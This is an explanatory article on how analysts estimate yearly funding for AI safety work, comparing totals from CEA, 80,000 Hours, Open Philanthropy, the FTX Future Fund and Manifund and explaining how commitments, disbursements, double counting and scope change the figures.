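# Estimates of total annual funding and spending on AI safety

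## What a yearly total of AI safety money adds up

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. Much of it is technical research on making AI models behave as their developers intend, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them for dangerous abilities. Other people in the field work on laws and international agreements, or train newcomers. Most of the money comes from private donors and foundations, governments, and AI companies. The largest private funder by far is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Governments pay for university research and run public institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies employ their own safety teams.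 The money also supports nonprofits and people who work alone on small grants.

Since 2017, analysts, most of them close to the field, have tried to add up the money that goes to AI safety each year. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early attempt from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), forecast about $9 million for 2017. CEA is a charity that promotes evidence-based giving. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of mostly private funders kept up to date by the crowdfunding platform Manifund, has rows for 2025 that add up to about $566 million. The field grew enormously between those years, but the two figures also count different things, so readers need to know what each includes before calculating a growth rate from them.

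### From pledge to spending

A grant usually passes through four stages. First, a donor announces a sum for a cause (a pledge). The donor then agrees to give a fixed amount to a particular recipient (a commitment) and pays it, often in instalments over several years (disbursements). Finally, the recipient spends the money on salaries, computing and rent.

Foreign aid statisticians have long had standard terms for the middle stages. The OECD's *Glossary of statistical terms and concepts of development finance* defines a commitment as a firm written obligation backed by the necessary funds. For aid from one country to another, the OECD records the full expected amount as a commitment, however long the payments take. A disbursement is the actual release of funds, and according to the glossary, disbursing a commitment can take several years.

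AI safety funders use the words more loosely. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers "committed" €50 million over three to seven years to a new grant programme that was still inviting applications, so most of that money had no recipient yet. A total of commitments can easily include pledges like this one.

The amounts a funder has announced, approved and disbursed can differ widely. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $815 million across all its programmes, including medical research. It had approved grant agreements for more than $750 million and disbursed nearly $200 million, according to reporting by Inside Philanthropy that Manifund cites. An analyst could enter any of these three amounts for the foundation in that year's total.

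To see the effect on a yearly total, suppose a foundation signs an agreement in September to give a research nonprofit $30 million over three years. It pays $6 million on signing, $10 million in each of the next two years, and the last $4 million in the fourth calendar year, after a final report. The nonprofit has to hire staff before it can spend much of the money.

| Stage counted | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
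|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment, in full | $30M | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Commitment, annualised | $10M | $10M | $10M | $0 |
| Disbursement | $6M | $10M | $10M | $4M |
| Spending by the recipient | $2M | $9M | $10M | $9M |

Annualising a grant means converting a multi-year sum into a yearly figure, here by dividing it evenly. Every row is a valid count and adds up to $30 million, but the first row shows funding collapsing in year 2, just as the nonprofit more than quadruples its spending. When new grants get bigger every year, full commitments are also much larger than what recipients spend. A total of those commitments is then a better guide to the work of the next few years than to the work of the year it is reported for.

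Totals from public grant databases mostly belong in the first row. Open Philanthropy's grants list includes *FAR AI — AI Field Building* (2024), a grant of $1.8 million over two years with a single award date, April 2024. Sorting the list by date puts the whole sum in 2024. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that received the grant, reports its income in a similar way. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces more than $30 million of funding commitments for 2025 and a plan to grow from 15 researchers to over 30 during the following year. Much of the money counted for 2025 therefore pays for later work.

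CEA's study counted money, as far as possible, in the year the work took place. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, awarded a round of research grants in 2015, and CEA assigned none of that money to 2015, 37% to 2016, 31% to 2017 and the rest to later years. The work started later partly because university offices take months to pass grants on to researchers. CEA based the percentages on aggregate data and acknowledged that they would be wrong for individual grants.

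Annualising a multi-year or part-year sum requires guesswork. Beckers's €50 million comes to roughly €7 million a year if it lasts seven years and €17 million if it lasts three. Manifund counts about $10 million for 2026. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, gave away about $9.1 million in the first ten months of 2026, which Manifund extrapolates to $11 million for the full year.

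### The basic sum

Once an analyst has chosen a stage, the arithmetic is short:

**Total = money from every counted source − transfers between counted sources**

The second term corrects for double counting, since money often passes through more than one funder. If a foundation gives $10 million to a smaller fund, and the fund passes all of it on to a researcher, both grant lists show $10 million. Together the lists total $20 million, although the researcher received only $10 million. The analyst therefore subtracts the transfer between the two counted sources once, which leaves $10 million. If the analyst had counted only one of the lists, there would be nothing to subtract.

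The fund's payment to the researcher is a regrant, meaning a grant made with money the fund received from another funder. Most such funds also raise money elsewhere. Suppose this one pays out $15 million in the year, $10 million of it from the foundation and $5 million from small donors. The total is the foundation's $10 million plus the fund's $15 million, minus the $10 million counted twice, or $15 million. Leaving the fund out would also avoid the double count, but it would omit the small donors' $5 million.

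Timing complicates this. If the foundation pays in December and the fund regrants in March, the analyst needs a consistent rule for which year to count the $10 million in, because subtracting it from both years would leave it out entirely. When the OECD tabulates the aid that developing countries receive, it counts what international agencies such as the World Bank pay out to those countries and ignores what donor governments paid in to the agencies. Applied to AI safety, that rule would count the $10 million in March, as the fund's spending.

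Money can also be counted twice without changing hands, once in a donor's published total for the year and again in that donor's list of individual grants. To avoid this, *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 dataset of the field's history, adds up only itemised grants and leaves out donor totals and pledges. Manifund makes no deduction for overlap in its table, but warns that some funding may appear in more than one row and says this should not change the overall picture much.

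### Narrow and broad scope

The total also depends on which work counts as AI safety. A narrow scope includes only work aimed at severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI, while a broad one adds related work such as policy, security, resilience, staff training and general AI reliability. CEA's study used a narrow scope. It covered organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, and left out near-term AI policy and mainstream computer science on checking and controlling software.

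Some grants are hard to classify. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records that in 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The centre studies technology and national security in general, and AI is a large part of its work. A broad count includes the whole grant, while a strict narrow count may include none of it. An analyst can also count a share of the grant, as CEA did for organisations that worked on AI safety only part of the time. The grant averages $11 million a year, more than CEA's forecast for the entire field two years earlier.

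### Grant-sum and staff-cost estimates

Most of the published totals are grant-sum estimates, which add up the grants that funders report for a year. The analyst collects the funders' lists, picks out the AI safety grants, sorts them by date and removes the transfers. This method captures money that moves from one organisation to another and leaves a public record, which includes most large foundation grants and many government research grants. A public institute's own budget is not a grant, so analysts who want to include it have to take it from government announcements and usually have to convert it to a yearly figure.

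Unpublished private giving is harder to count. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, does not publish an itemised list of its grants. Manifund's funding database, Trace, lists $15 million in giving by the fund for 2025, most of it a lump estimate. *Announcing Trace* argues that guesses are more helpful than nothing, and the database marks them as estimates. Trace also uses AI to sort most grants by cause, and Manifund cautions that the labels may be inaccurate. By November 2026 Trace was tracking $3.5 billion of AI safety funding, but that figure covers all years back to 2007, so it is little help in estimating the total for any single year.

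Even funders that publish their grants often do so late. This publication lag, the delay between making a grant and listing it in a public database, tends to make the most recent year in a grant-sum estimate look too small. One example is the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants and closed in August 2026. Manifund found that the fund's recorded giving for 2026 rose from $0.3 million to $0.69 million within two weeks that autumn because seven grants from the first quarter were added to the database late.

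The work that AI companies do in-house leaves no grant record at all. For this part analysts use a staff-cost estimate, a guess at a company's safety budget:

**Safety budget = number of safety staff × average pay × a multiplier for other costs**

The multiplier covers office space, computing and everything else an employee needs. The method includes company teams that a sum of grants leaves out, but every input is uncertain, starting with who counts as safety staff. CEA used a simpler version with a flat $300,000 per researcher, including computing. It estimated how much time people spent on safety by talking to some of them and to researchers outside the companies.

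High company pay also distorts the total. When a researcher leaves a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI, their cost in CEA's model rises roughly tenfold, though they may be doing much the same work. Several key researchers made such moves in 2016, and CEA thought the rise in company spending might overstate the field's actual growth.

One kind of estimate counts payments between organisations and the other counts payrolls, so analysts can add them together. They would count money twice, however, if they included a grant to an organisation whose staff they had already counted, such as the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017. Neither method handles gifts in kind well. Manifund's table, for example, leaves out the computing worth $250 million over five years that the chipmaker NVIDIA committed in October 2026 to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

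### The headline totals

The most quoted totals differ on nearly all of these points. CEA's figures are for spending and include company researchers. A later total for 2024, about $111 million, adds up published grants, including a US government research programme and AI companies' grants to outsiders, but excludes company teams. Funders' own statements can differ sharply from such counts. That total includes about $64 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whereas Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments for the same year at $168 million. Coefficient's figure covers security and training as well as technical research, and Manifund has found that Coefficient's public database omits some large grants.

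Manifund's list excludes company teams and government institutes, and its 2026 column is a forecast that combines stated plans with Manifund's own estimates. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, from summer 2026, gave totals of roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The table uses the November version.

| Year | Total | Scope | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
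| 2014 | $1.75M | Narrow | Spending at two research institutes (CEA) |
| 2016 | $6.6M | Narrow | Spending, including company researchers (CEA) |
| 2017 | $9.1M, forecast | Narrow | Spending, including company researchers (CEA) |
| 2024 | $111M | Narrow | Published grants, without company teams |
| 2024 | $168M | Broad | One funder's commitments (Coefficient Giving) |
| 2025 | $351M | Broad | One funder's commitments (Coefficient Giving) |
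| 2025 | $566M | Broad | Listed funders, overlaps not removed (Manifund) |
| 2026 | $1.85B, expected | Broad | Listed funders, overlaps not removed (Manifund) |

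## The first totals, 2014 to 2019

Sebastian Farquhar wrote *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* for CEA in February 2017. He looked for organisations' budgets, whereas most later analysts have looked for funders' grants. He included an organisation if it described itself as focused on AI safety or if people in the field told him it was. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose grants fill much of his list, funded the research project behind the study, as CEA acknowledges.

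### The list and its figures

The study's data table lists 45 programmes at about 33 organisations. Most of the programmes (32) are small research projects that FLI funded, none of which cost more than about $130,000 in 2016. CEA wrote that more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes that year, so the total leaves out spending by about a third of them.

The figure for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit doing mathematical work on AI safety, came from its published spending plans. The figure for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, came from a conversation. For companies, CEA guessed the number of safety researchers and multiplied it by its flat rate of $300,000 each. It guessed that Google DeepMind had three or four, which gives about $1 million for 2016. It guessed one and a half for OpenAI ($450,000) and half of one for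 Google Brain, another Google research team ($150,000).

| Type of work ($M) | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical, companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical, nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics and outreach | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 1.26 |
| Rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | no figure |
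| **Total** | **1.75** | **3.28** | **6.56** | **9.09** |

Strategy is research on the long-run course of AI and how governments and others should handle it. Technical research received 54% of the money in 2014 and 71% in 2016. CEA worried that other work was falling behind and suggested that the field might need a master's or PhD course to train people in strategy and policy.

The published breakdown contains some errors that don't affect the totals. It lists $1.10 million for outreach and $0.16 million for ethics in 2017, but these figures are reversed in the data table, where most of the ethics money goes to two new programmes at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. CEA wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but the increase in its figures is about 60%.

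The 2017 figures are much less reliable than those for the other years. CEA called them "a very loose guess" and had not asked the new research centres how fast they could hire. The Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon programmes and a new centre at Berkeley each appear at exactly $500,000, and together they account for $1.4 million of the $2.5 million rise over 2016. The forecast leaves out FLI's next round of grants and a centre that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was planning. The missing grants probably made little difference to the 2017 total, since FLI was still taking applications in February 2018 (Kumar, 2018, *FLI January, 2018 Newsletter*).

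The same study also includes a higher 2017 total of $10.5 million. CEA had no 2017 budget figure for the Center for Applied Rationality, which offered rationality training to people in the field, so it left the centre out of the table but assumed $1 million for it in the charts. That brings the total to about $10.1 million, and CEA does not explain the remaining $0.4 million. The table's lower total is better for measuring growth, because adding $1 million for the centre in 2017 would make an existing budget look like new funding. The centre had already spent $920,000 in 2015, but the table includes none of that and only $40,000 for 2016.

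### What moved the figures

In 2014 almost all the work took place at MIRI and FHI, so the first total is the sum of their budgets, $0.95 million and $0.80 million. The next year MIRI's budget grew by $0.7 million, and the first safety researchers at companies added another $0.7 million. Those two changes account for nearly all of the rise to $3.28 million.

The total doubled again in 2016, and this time much of the new money came through FLI. Elon Musk had given FLI $10 million in 2015 for a programme of research grants. Open Philanthropy added a grant, which it reviewed in *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). The programme paid for the 32 small projects and for a new centre for AI strategy research at FHI. Together these cost about $2.25 million in 2016, a third of the year's total. CEA listed the centre only under FHI to avoid counting its money twice, but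 warned that some double counting might remain.

CEA's rule of counting money when the work is done made a large difference to these years. The 32 projects account for about $1.75 million in 2016, which CEA assumed was 37% of their grants. The grants were therefore worth roughly $4.7 million altogether. If CEA had counted that whole sum in 2015, when FLI awarded it, the totals would have looked like this:

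| FLI project grants counted | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the work is done (CEA) | $1.8M | $3.3M | $6.6M | $9.1M |
| When FLI awarded them | $1.8M | $8.0M | $4.8M | $7.6M |

The second row shows a sharp rise in 2015 and a fall in 2016, even though dozens of new projects were starting work then. The steady growth in the first row is closer to what happened, although it depends on CEA's assumption about how quickly the researchers spent their grants.

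Open Philanthropy was still a small funder of the field in 2016. It had argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that much more work on these risks could productively be done, but it had doubts about some of the groups already doing it. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the institute's research agenda. A year later it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. It also awarded FHI just under $2 million in March 2017.

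Those grants were much smaller than the one Open Philanthropy made to OpenAI the same month. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, put its 2017 grants for risks from advanced AI at about $40 million. OpenAI received $30 million of that. Another $6.5 million went to MIRI and to technical safety research at Berkeley and Stanford.

Karnofsky's total is more than four times CEA's forecast for the whole field in the same year. Part of the gap is money CEA could not have foreseen in February. Most of it comes from the OpenAI grant, which Open Philanthropy counted in full.

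### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, little more than a year old. When it asked about money for safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversaw its work on safety and governance.

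The argument for counting the whole grant as AI safety money is that Open Philanthropy made it to reduce risk. Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, and wanted to influence its approach to safety. It expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the work the money would fund. Open Philanthropy also filed the grant under risks from advanced AI, so totals for that category in its database include all $30 million.

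But a total of safety spending is supposed to measure safety work, and Open Philanthropy wrote that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art in AI. CEA had forecast that OpenAI would spend $450,000 on safety research in 2017. Even if the grant paid for all of that research, the research would have used less than 5% of one year's instalment. OpenAI may have hired more safety researchers because of the grant or Karnofsky's place on the board, which would justify counting a larger share of the grant.

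If none of the OpenAI grant counts, CEA's forecast stays at $9.1 million. If some of it counts, the analyst should first subtract the $450,000 for OpenAI's own researchers, since the grant may be paying them, and then add the chosen share. The one-third share is only an example.

| Share of the grant counted as safety | 2017 total, grant annualised | 2017 total, full commitment |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9.1M | $9.1M |
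| One third | $12.0M | $18.6M |
| All | $18.6M | $38.6M |

The highest total is more than four times the lowest, although both use the same budget for every other organisation. The choice matters just as much for Open Philanthropy's own giving in 2017, which is $40 million if the whole OpenAI grant counts, $20 million if a third does, and $10 million if none does.

The lowest row is the most reasonable for a total with a narrow scope, because it includes the safety researchers OpenAI was thought to have and leaves out the rest of its research. The whole grant belongs in a history of what Open Philanthropy spent to reduce AI risk, which is a different quantity. Adding Open Philanthropy's 2017 grants to MIRI and FHI on top of CEA's forecast would count that money twice, because the forecast already includes both institutes' budgets.

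### $40 million for 2019

The next widely cited total comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). 80,000 Hours is a career advice nonprofit in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. The article estimates that the movement's donors gave $416 million to all causes in 2019, of which $40 million, or about 10%, went to reducing potential risks from AI.

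80,000 Hours made the estimate in early 2020, mainly from Open Philanthropy's grants database. It averaged the grants for each cause from 2017 to 2019, because Open Philanthropy often made grants lasting three years or more and the yearly sums fluctuated. It then made "some minor adjustments", which it did not list.

80,000 Hours had to guess how much other donors gave. It roughly tallied the medium-sized donors it knew of and rounded up a little, which gave $30 million a year for work on the long-term future and on building the movement. It divided this sum between AI and the other causes according to its general impressions, but did not publish AI's share. It called all the figures "extremely rough" and had not checked them with the people involved.

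The scope is narrower than CEA's in one way and broader in another. 80,000 Hours counted only donors who gave explicitly as part of effective altruism, so its figure excludes government research grants and companies' spending on their own safety teams. But Open Philanthropy's AI category covered more than the organisations on CEA's list, including policy work and general support for OpenAI. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Open Philanthropy lists grants to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown policy centre it helped found in 2019.

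A three-year average counts the $30 million OpenAI grant at its actual yearly instalment of $10 million. It overstates CSET's five-year founding grant of $55 million, adding $18 million a year instead of $11 million. 80,000 Hours probably included the CSET grant, since a plain sum of Open Philanthropy's AI grants would include it, though the unlisted adjustments may have reduced the amount.

The same article also gives a larger figure for AI, $83 million, which readers could easily mistake for spending. This includes $43 million for the labour of about 430 highly engaged members of the movement who worked on AI. 80,000 Hours valued each person's labour at $100,000 but warned that this could be wrong by a factor of ten. Grants paid some of these people's salaries, so treating the total as spending would count some money twice.

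In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks to humanity's survival, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing risk from AI in 2020. His estimate was narrow in scope but not limited to one group of donors. The bottom of his range is close to CEA's forecast for 2017, and the top is above the 80,000 Hours figure for 2019. The range is consistent with anything from very little growth since 2017 to a fivefold rise.

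Later, 80,000 Hours settled on the top of that range. In its introduction to the problem, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Benjamin Hilton estimated that around $50 million went to reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020. He also estimated that about 300 people were working directly on the problem when he wrote it. Dividing the funding by the headcount gives roughly $170,000 per person, which is plausible for a mix of nonprofit, university and company researchers. This is a weak check, however, because the headcount is for a later year and Hilton's 90% confidence interval for it ran from about 100 to about 1,500.

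### From $9 million to $40 million

The 80,000 Hours figure for 2019 is more than four times CEA's forecast for 2017, but a fairer comparison would exclude the items that only one of them counted. CEA included $2.1 million for company researchers, which 80,000 Hours left out. The 80,000 Hours average includes $10 million a year for OpenAI and as much as $18 million a year for CSET, whose work on security and technology policy was mostly outside CEA's scope.

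| What the totals include | 2017 (CEA) | 2019 (80,000 Hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $9.1M | $40M | 4.4 |
| Without company teams or the OpenAI grant | $7.0M | $30M | 4.3 |
| Also without CSET, if the average includes its whole grant | $7.0M | $12M | 1.7 |

If the average includes the whole CSET grant, two grants account for $28 million of the $40 million, and funding for the kind of work CEA counted grew but did not double. If 80,000 Hours cut the CSET grant heavily in its adjustments, that funding grew more.

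Even the figures in the last row measure different things. CEA forecast what organisations would spend in 2017, while 80,000 Hours averaged what Open Philanthropy had promised and added a guess for everyone else. The average is also of little use for measuring change between 2017 and 2019, because it includes grants from all three years. A $30 million grant from March 2017 raises the 2019 figure as much as a $30 million grant made in 2019 would. Open Philanthropy's grants for 2017 alone came to $40 million, the same as the later average.

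Some of the growth was real. CEA's figures, which use one method throughout, rise from $1.75 million in 2014 to $6.56 million in 2016. CEA forecast a further rise for 2017, and at least some of it was likely. Open Philanthropy's new grants to Berkeley and Stanford were not on CEA's list. *Timeline of AI safety* records that in 2017 people who had made fortunes in cryptocurrency donated to MIRI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, began funding grants through the new Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and the Long-Term Future Fund opened the same year.

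The rise from $9 million to $40 million is therefore partly due to growth, but probably due more to the change of method. Within CEA's narrow scope, the evidence fits a rough doubling between 2017 and 2019 better than a quadrupling. The increase was larger with a broad scope, because CSET was a new institution with a large budget.

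## 2020 to 2022: larger grants, the FTX Future Fund and investment in AI companies

AI safety grants passed $100 million a year in 2022, after a dip in 2020 and a jump in 2021. Part of the 2022 money came from a new funder, the FTX Future Fund, which opened that February and closed in November when its parent company, FTX, went bankrupt. FTX's founder also led a $580 million investment in Anthropic, an AI company started in 2021 by former OpenAI staff. The 2022 total is about $114 million, or about $694 million if that investment is included.

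### Open Philanthropy and SFF

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs a grant process with money mainly from Jaan Tallinn. Its public list, together with figures for Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, gives this series:

| AI safety grants | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | about $15M | $82M | about $75M |
| SFF | $2M | $5M | $7M |
| FTX Future Fund | none | none | $32M |
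| **Total** | **$17M** | **$87M** | **$114M** |

Only Open Philanthropy's 2021 figure is a published total, $81.7 million in AI grants according to the 2026 dataset of the field's history. The 2020 figure is inferred from *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (Grilo, 2022), which fits a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021. Combined with the known totals for 2015, 2016, 2017 and 2021, the slope, average and scatter of Grilo's data imply about $60 million for 2019 and between $10 million and $20 million for 2020.

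The 2022 figure was calculated by subtraction. A later overview of the field's funding, which is also the source of the $111 million total for 2024, puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at about $336 million through 2023, including $46 million for 2023. Subtracting that $46 million and roughly $216 million for 2015 to 2021 leaves about $75 million for 2022. This estimate could easily be off by $20 million, because it absorbs any difference in how the sources classify grants.

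Grilo's line rises by about $9 million a year, but it explains only 42% of the variation between years. With seven data points, the rise could still be chance (p = 0.11). A few large multi-year grants make the totals jump about. Open Philanthropy's $55 million for CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, makes up most of the 2019 total. In 2021 it gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The picture changes if an analyst spreads just these two grants over the years they cover:

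| Open Philanthropy's AI grants | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every grant in full in its award year | $60M | $15M | $82M |
| The two five-year grants annualised | $16M | $26M | $84M |

Funding falls by three quarters in 2020 in the first row but grows every year in the second. The second row is the better guide to whether researchers had more money in 2020 than in 2019.

Delays in publishing grants also affected these totals. In *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, tetraspace (2021) asked forecasters to predict the 2021 total for AI. The question closed on 28 February 2022 with an official answer of $64.1 million, almost $18 million below the later figure. Open Philanthropy probably added the missing grants that spring, since Grilo's statistics from July 2022 fit the higher total much better.

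The same thing seems to have happened a year later. In November 2022, *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (Sempere, 2022) charted Open Philanthropy's giving, and a reader asked why 2022 looked so much lower than 2021. The charts included only grants already in the database. Open Philanthropy awarded $5.16 million to a research nonprofit that same month (Open Philanthropy, *Center for AI Safety*, 2022), and charts made in November could easily have missed a grant like that.

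SFF publishes its grants promptly but does not sort them by cause. The listed grants total $5.4 million for 2020, $19.4 million for 2021 and $18.2 million for 2022. An older copy of its home page, kept by Longterm Wiki, shows $5 million, $20 million and $16 million. Much of this money went to causes other than AI safety. The 2022 list includes $500,000 for 1Day Sooner, which campaigns for volunteers in vaccine trials, and $437,000 for a group working on voting methods.

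The SFF row in the first table therefore counts only recipients that work mainly on AI. It leaves out Lightcone Infrastructure, which received $1 million in late 2022 and runs LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish. A broader count would include it. SFF's AI total for 2022 also depends on large grants, since the Alignment Research Center's $2.2 million is almost a third of it.

### The Future Fund's many totals

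FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent donor in effective altruism. At its launch, the FTX Future Fund planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022, and possibly up to $1 billion. It covered AI, pandemics and other issues affecting humanity's long-term future.

The FTX Future Fund's only detailed accounts are from the end of June 2022. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, with another $25 million likely soon. AI accounted for 76 of them, worth $20 million. More than half of the AI money came through a trial in which the fund gave over 100 outsiders budgets and usually approved the grants they proposed within three days. The largest AI grant the outsiders chose was $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant based on language models.

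By 1 September the fund said it had awarded $160 million, Fortune (2022) reported. After the collapse, EA Forum's *Future Fund*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism movement's main forum, put the grants it had made at around $100 million. These figures cover all causes, and each describes a different date or stage:

| Amount | Causes | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| $100M to $1B | All | Plan for 2022, announced in February |
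| $132M | All | Grants and investments by the end of June |
| $160M | All | Awards by 1 September |
| about $100M | All | Grants made, as estimated after the collapse |
| $20M | AI | Grants and investments by the end of June |
| $32M | AI | Grants up to 1 August |
| $18.7M | AI | Grants to named recipients |

The overview of the field's funding gives both $20 million and $32 million for the FTX Future Fund's AI safety grants, mostly because the two figures cover different periods. The lower figure covers February to June and matches the fund's own update. The higher figure comes from the author's count of grants in the fund's database up to 1 August. The overview describes this period as February to August, but it includes only one more month of grants than the lower figure. A $6.6 million grant that FTX made in July to Redwood Research, a safety research nonprofit, probably explains more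 than half of the increase.

The $18.7 million comes from the 2026 dataset. The fund's total for all causes was $160 million by September, and most of the difference between the two figures is money for pandemic preparedness, effective altruism and other work outside AI safety. The dataset is therefore misleading when it describes the $160 million as pledged at launch and the difference as money that never arrived. The fund did leave some promises unpaid, but the amount can't be calculated from these two figures.

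### Grants that recipients had to return

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and its creditors had a claim on money it had recently given away. Many recipients had to return donations from the three months before the filing, which is why the overview stops at 1 August. US bankruptcy law makes payments from the 90 days before a filing the easiest to recover, but recipients may have to return older ones too.

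Recipients also lost grant money that had been promised but not yet paid. Building a Stronger Future, another Bankman-Fried foundation, was due to pay the news organisation ProPublica instalments in April 2023 and April 2024, but put both on hold, according to Fortune. That grant was unrelated to AI, but any Future Fund grant with instalments still due had the same problem.

To see how this affects a yearly total, suppose the fund awarded a research group $1 million in June 2022 and paid $600,000 of it before the collapse. Suppose also that the group returned $200,000 to the bankruptcy estate in 2024.

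| What the analyst counts | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The award as announced | $1.0M | $0 |
| Payments, with the return in the year it happens | $0.6M | −$0.2M |
| Payments, with 2022 corrected for the return | $0.4M | $0 |

The first row includes $400,000 that the group never received, so an analyst should drop that row once the fund has closed. The choice between the other two rows depends on whether the group spent the $200,000 it did receive. If it kept the money in the bank until it had to return it, the money never paid for research, and the corrected figure is right. If it had already spent the money, the work took place in 2022, and the loss belongs in 2024, when the group had to find $200,000 elsewhere.

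Replacement grants can also inflate the total. If a second funder gives the group $200,000 to cover the repayment, public lists show both grants, although the group has only enough money to do the work once. The analyst has to subtract the returned money.

The overview simplifies this bookkeeping by treating every grant before August as paid and kept, and every later one as lost. Some of the earlier grants probably had unpaid instalments, and some recipients may have kept later grants. The $32 million is therefore a good estimate of what the fund awarded to AI safety before August, but recipients probably kept somewhat less.

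Awards and payments can differ even when the funder doesn't go bankrupt, though usually by less. From January 2022 to April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $13.0 million in grants and paid out $12.16 million, a gap of about 6%, according to *April 2023*, a report on the fund (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The report's heading gives a third figure, $12.6 million.

### Shares in Anthropic

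Bankman-Fried and other FTX employees led a $580 million funding round for Anthropic in 2022, according to Sempere (2022). The $580 million includes money from other investors. It is about five times the total of all AI safety grants in the series for that year.

Unlike a grantmaker, who gives money away, an investor in an AI company receives shares in return. These may be worth as much as the investor paid, or more, and the investor can sell them later. The company can usually spend the money on any part of its business, not only on AI safety.

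The table shows the 2022 total under different ways of counting the round. The 10% share is only an example, not an estimate of what Anthropic spent on safety.

| Treatment of the Anthropic round | Total for 2022 |
|---|---|
| Left out | $114M |
| 10% counted as safety, spread over three years | $133M |
| 10% counted as safety, all in 2022 | $172M |
| Counted in full | $694M |

There is a reasonable case for counting some of the investment in Anthropic as safety funding. Anthropic's founders presented safety as the reason for the company, and it soon became an important centre for research into what happens inside AI models. Some of that research requires large, modern models, which were far too expensive for most nonprofits to build. Anthropic could not have employed its safety researchers without investors' money. An analyst who counts Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, most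 of which also supported general AI development, would need a reason to treat Anthropic differently.

One such reason is that FTX acquired an asset, whereas Open Philanthropy received no shares for its grant to OpenAI. FTX's bankruptcy estate later sold its Anthropic shares for more than FTX had paid and used the proceeds to repay creditors. If an investor knowingly pays more for shares than they are worth, the excess is a gift and belongs in a total of donations. The profitable sale doesn't prove that FTX paid a fair price in 2022, but it isn't evidence of a gift either.

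Including investment in Anthropic would distort either kind of total. The company needed most of its capital for computing and staff to develop general-purpose models, and those costs would be much larger than the safety research in any figure that included them. Analysts can count its safety work more directly by estimating the cost of its safety staff each year. Adding a share of the investment as well would count the same salaries twice.

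The best total for 2022 therefore excludes the round from the grants and adds a separate estimate for company safety teams. An error in the rough figure for Open Philanthropy wouldn't change this. If its grants came to $55 million rather than $75 million, the total would be $94 million without the round and $674 million with it.

### Venture capital for safety startups

Investors have since put money into smaller companies that sell AI safety or security products. The 2026 dataset lists five funding rounds worth about $268 million:

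| Company | Amount raised | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | $108.5M | Security for AI systems |
| HiddenLayer | $50M | Security for AI systems |
| Goodfire | $50M | Understanding how models work inside |
| Gray Swan | $40M | Testing and protecting AI models |
| Lakera | $20M | Security for AI applications |

The dataset counts this money separately from its $764 million of grants because the investors expect a return. It also excludes Anthropic's 2022 round, which was more than twice as large as all five together. The $268 million therefore covers only companies that specialise in safety or security, and is a poor measure of how much investors have put into safety research at companies that also build large models.

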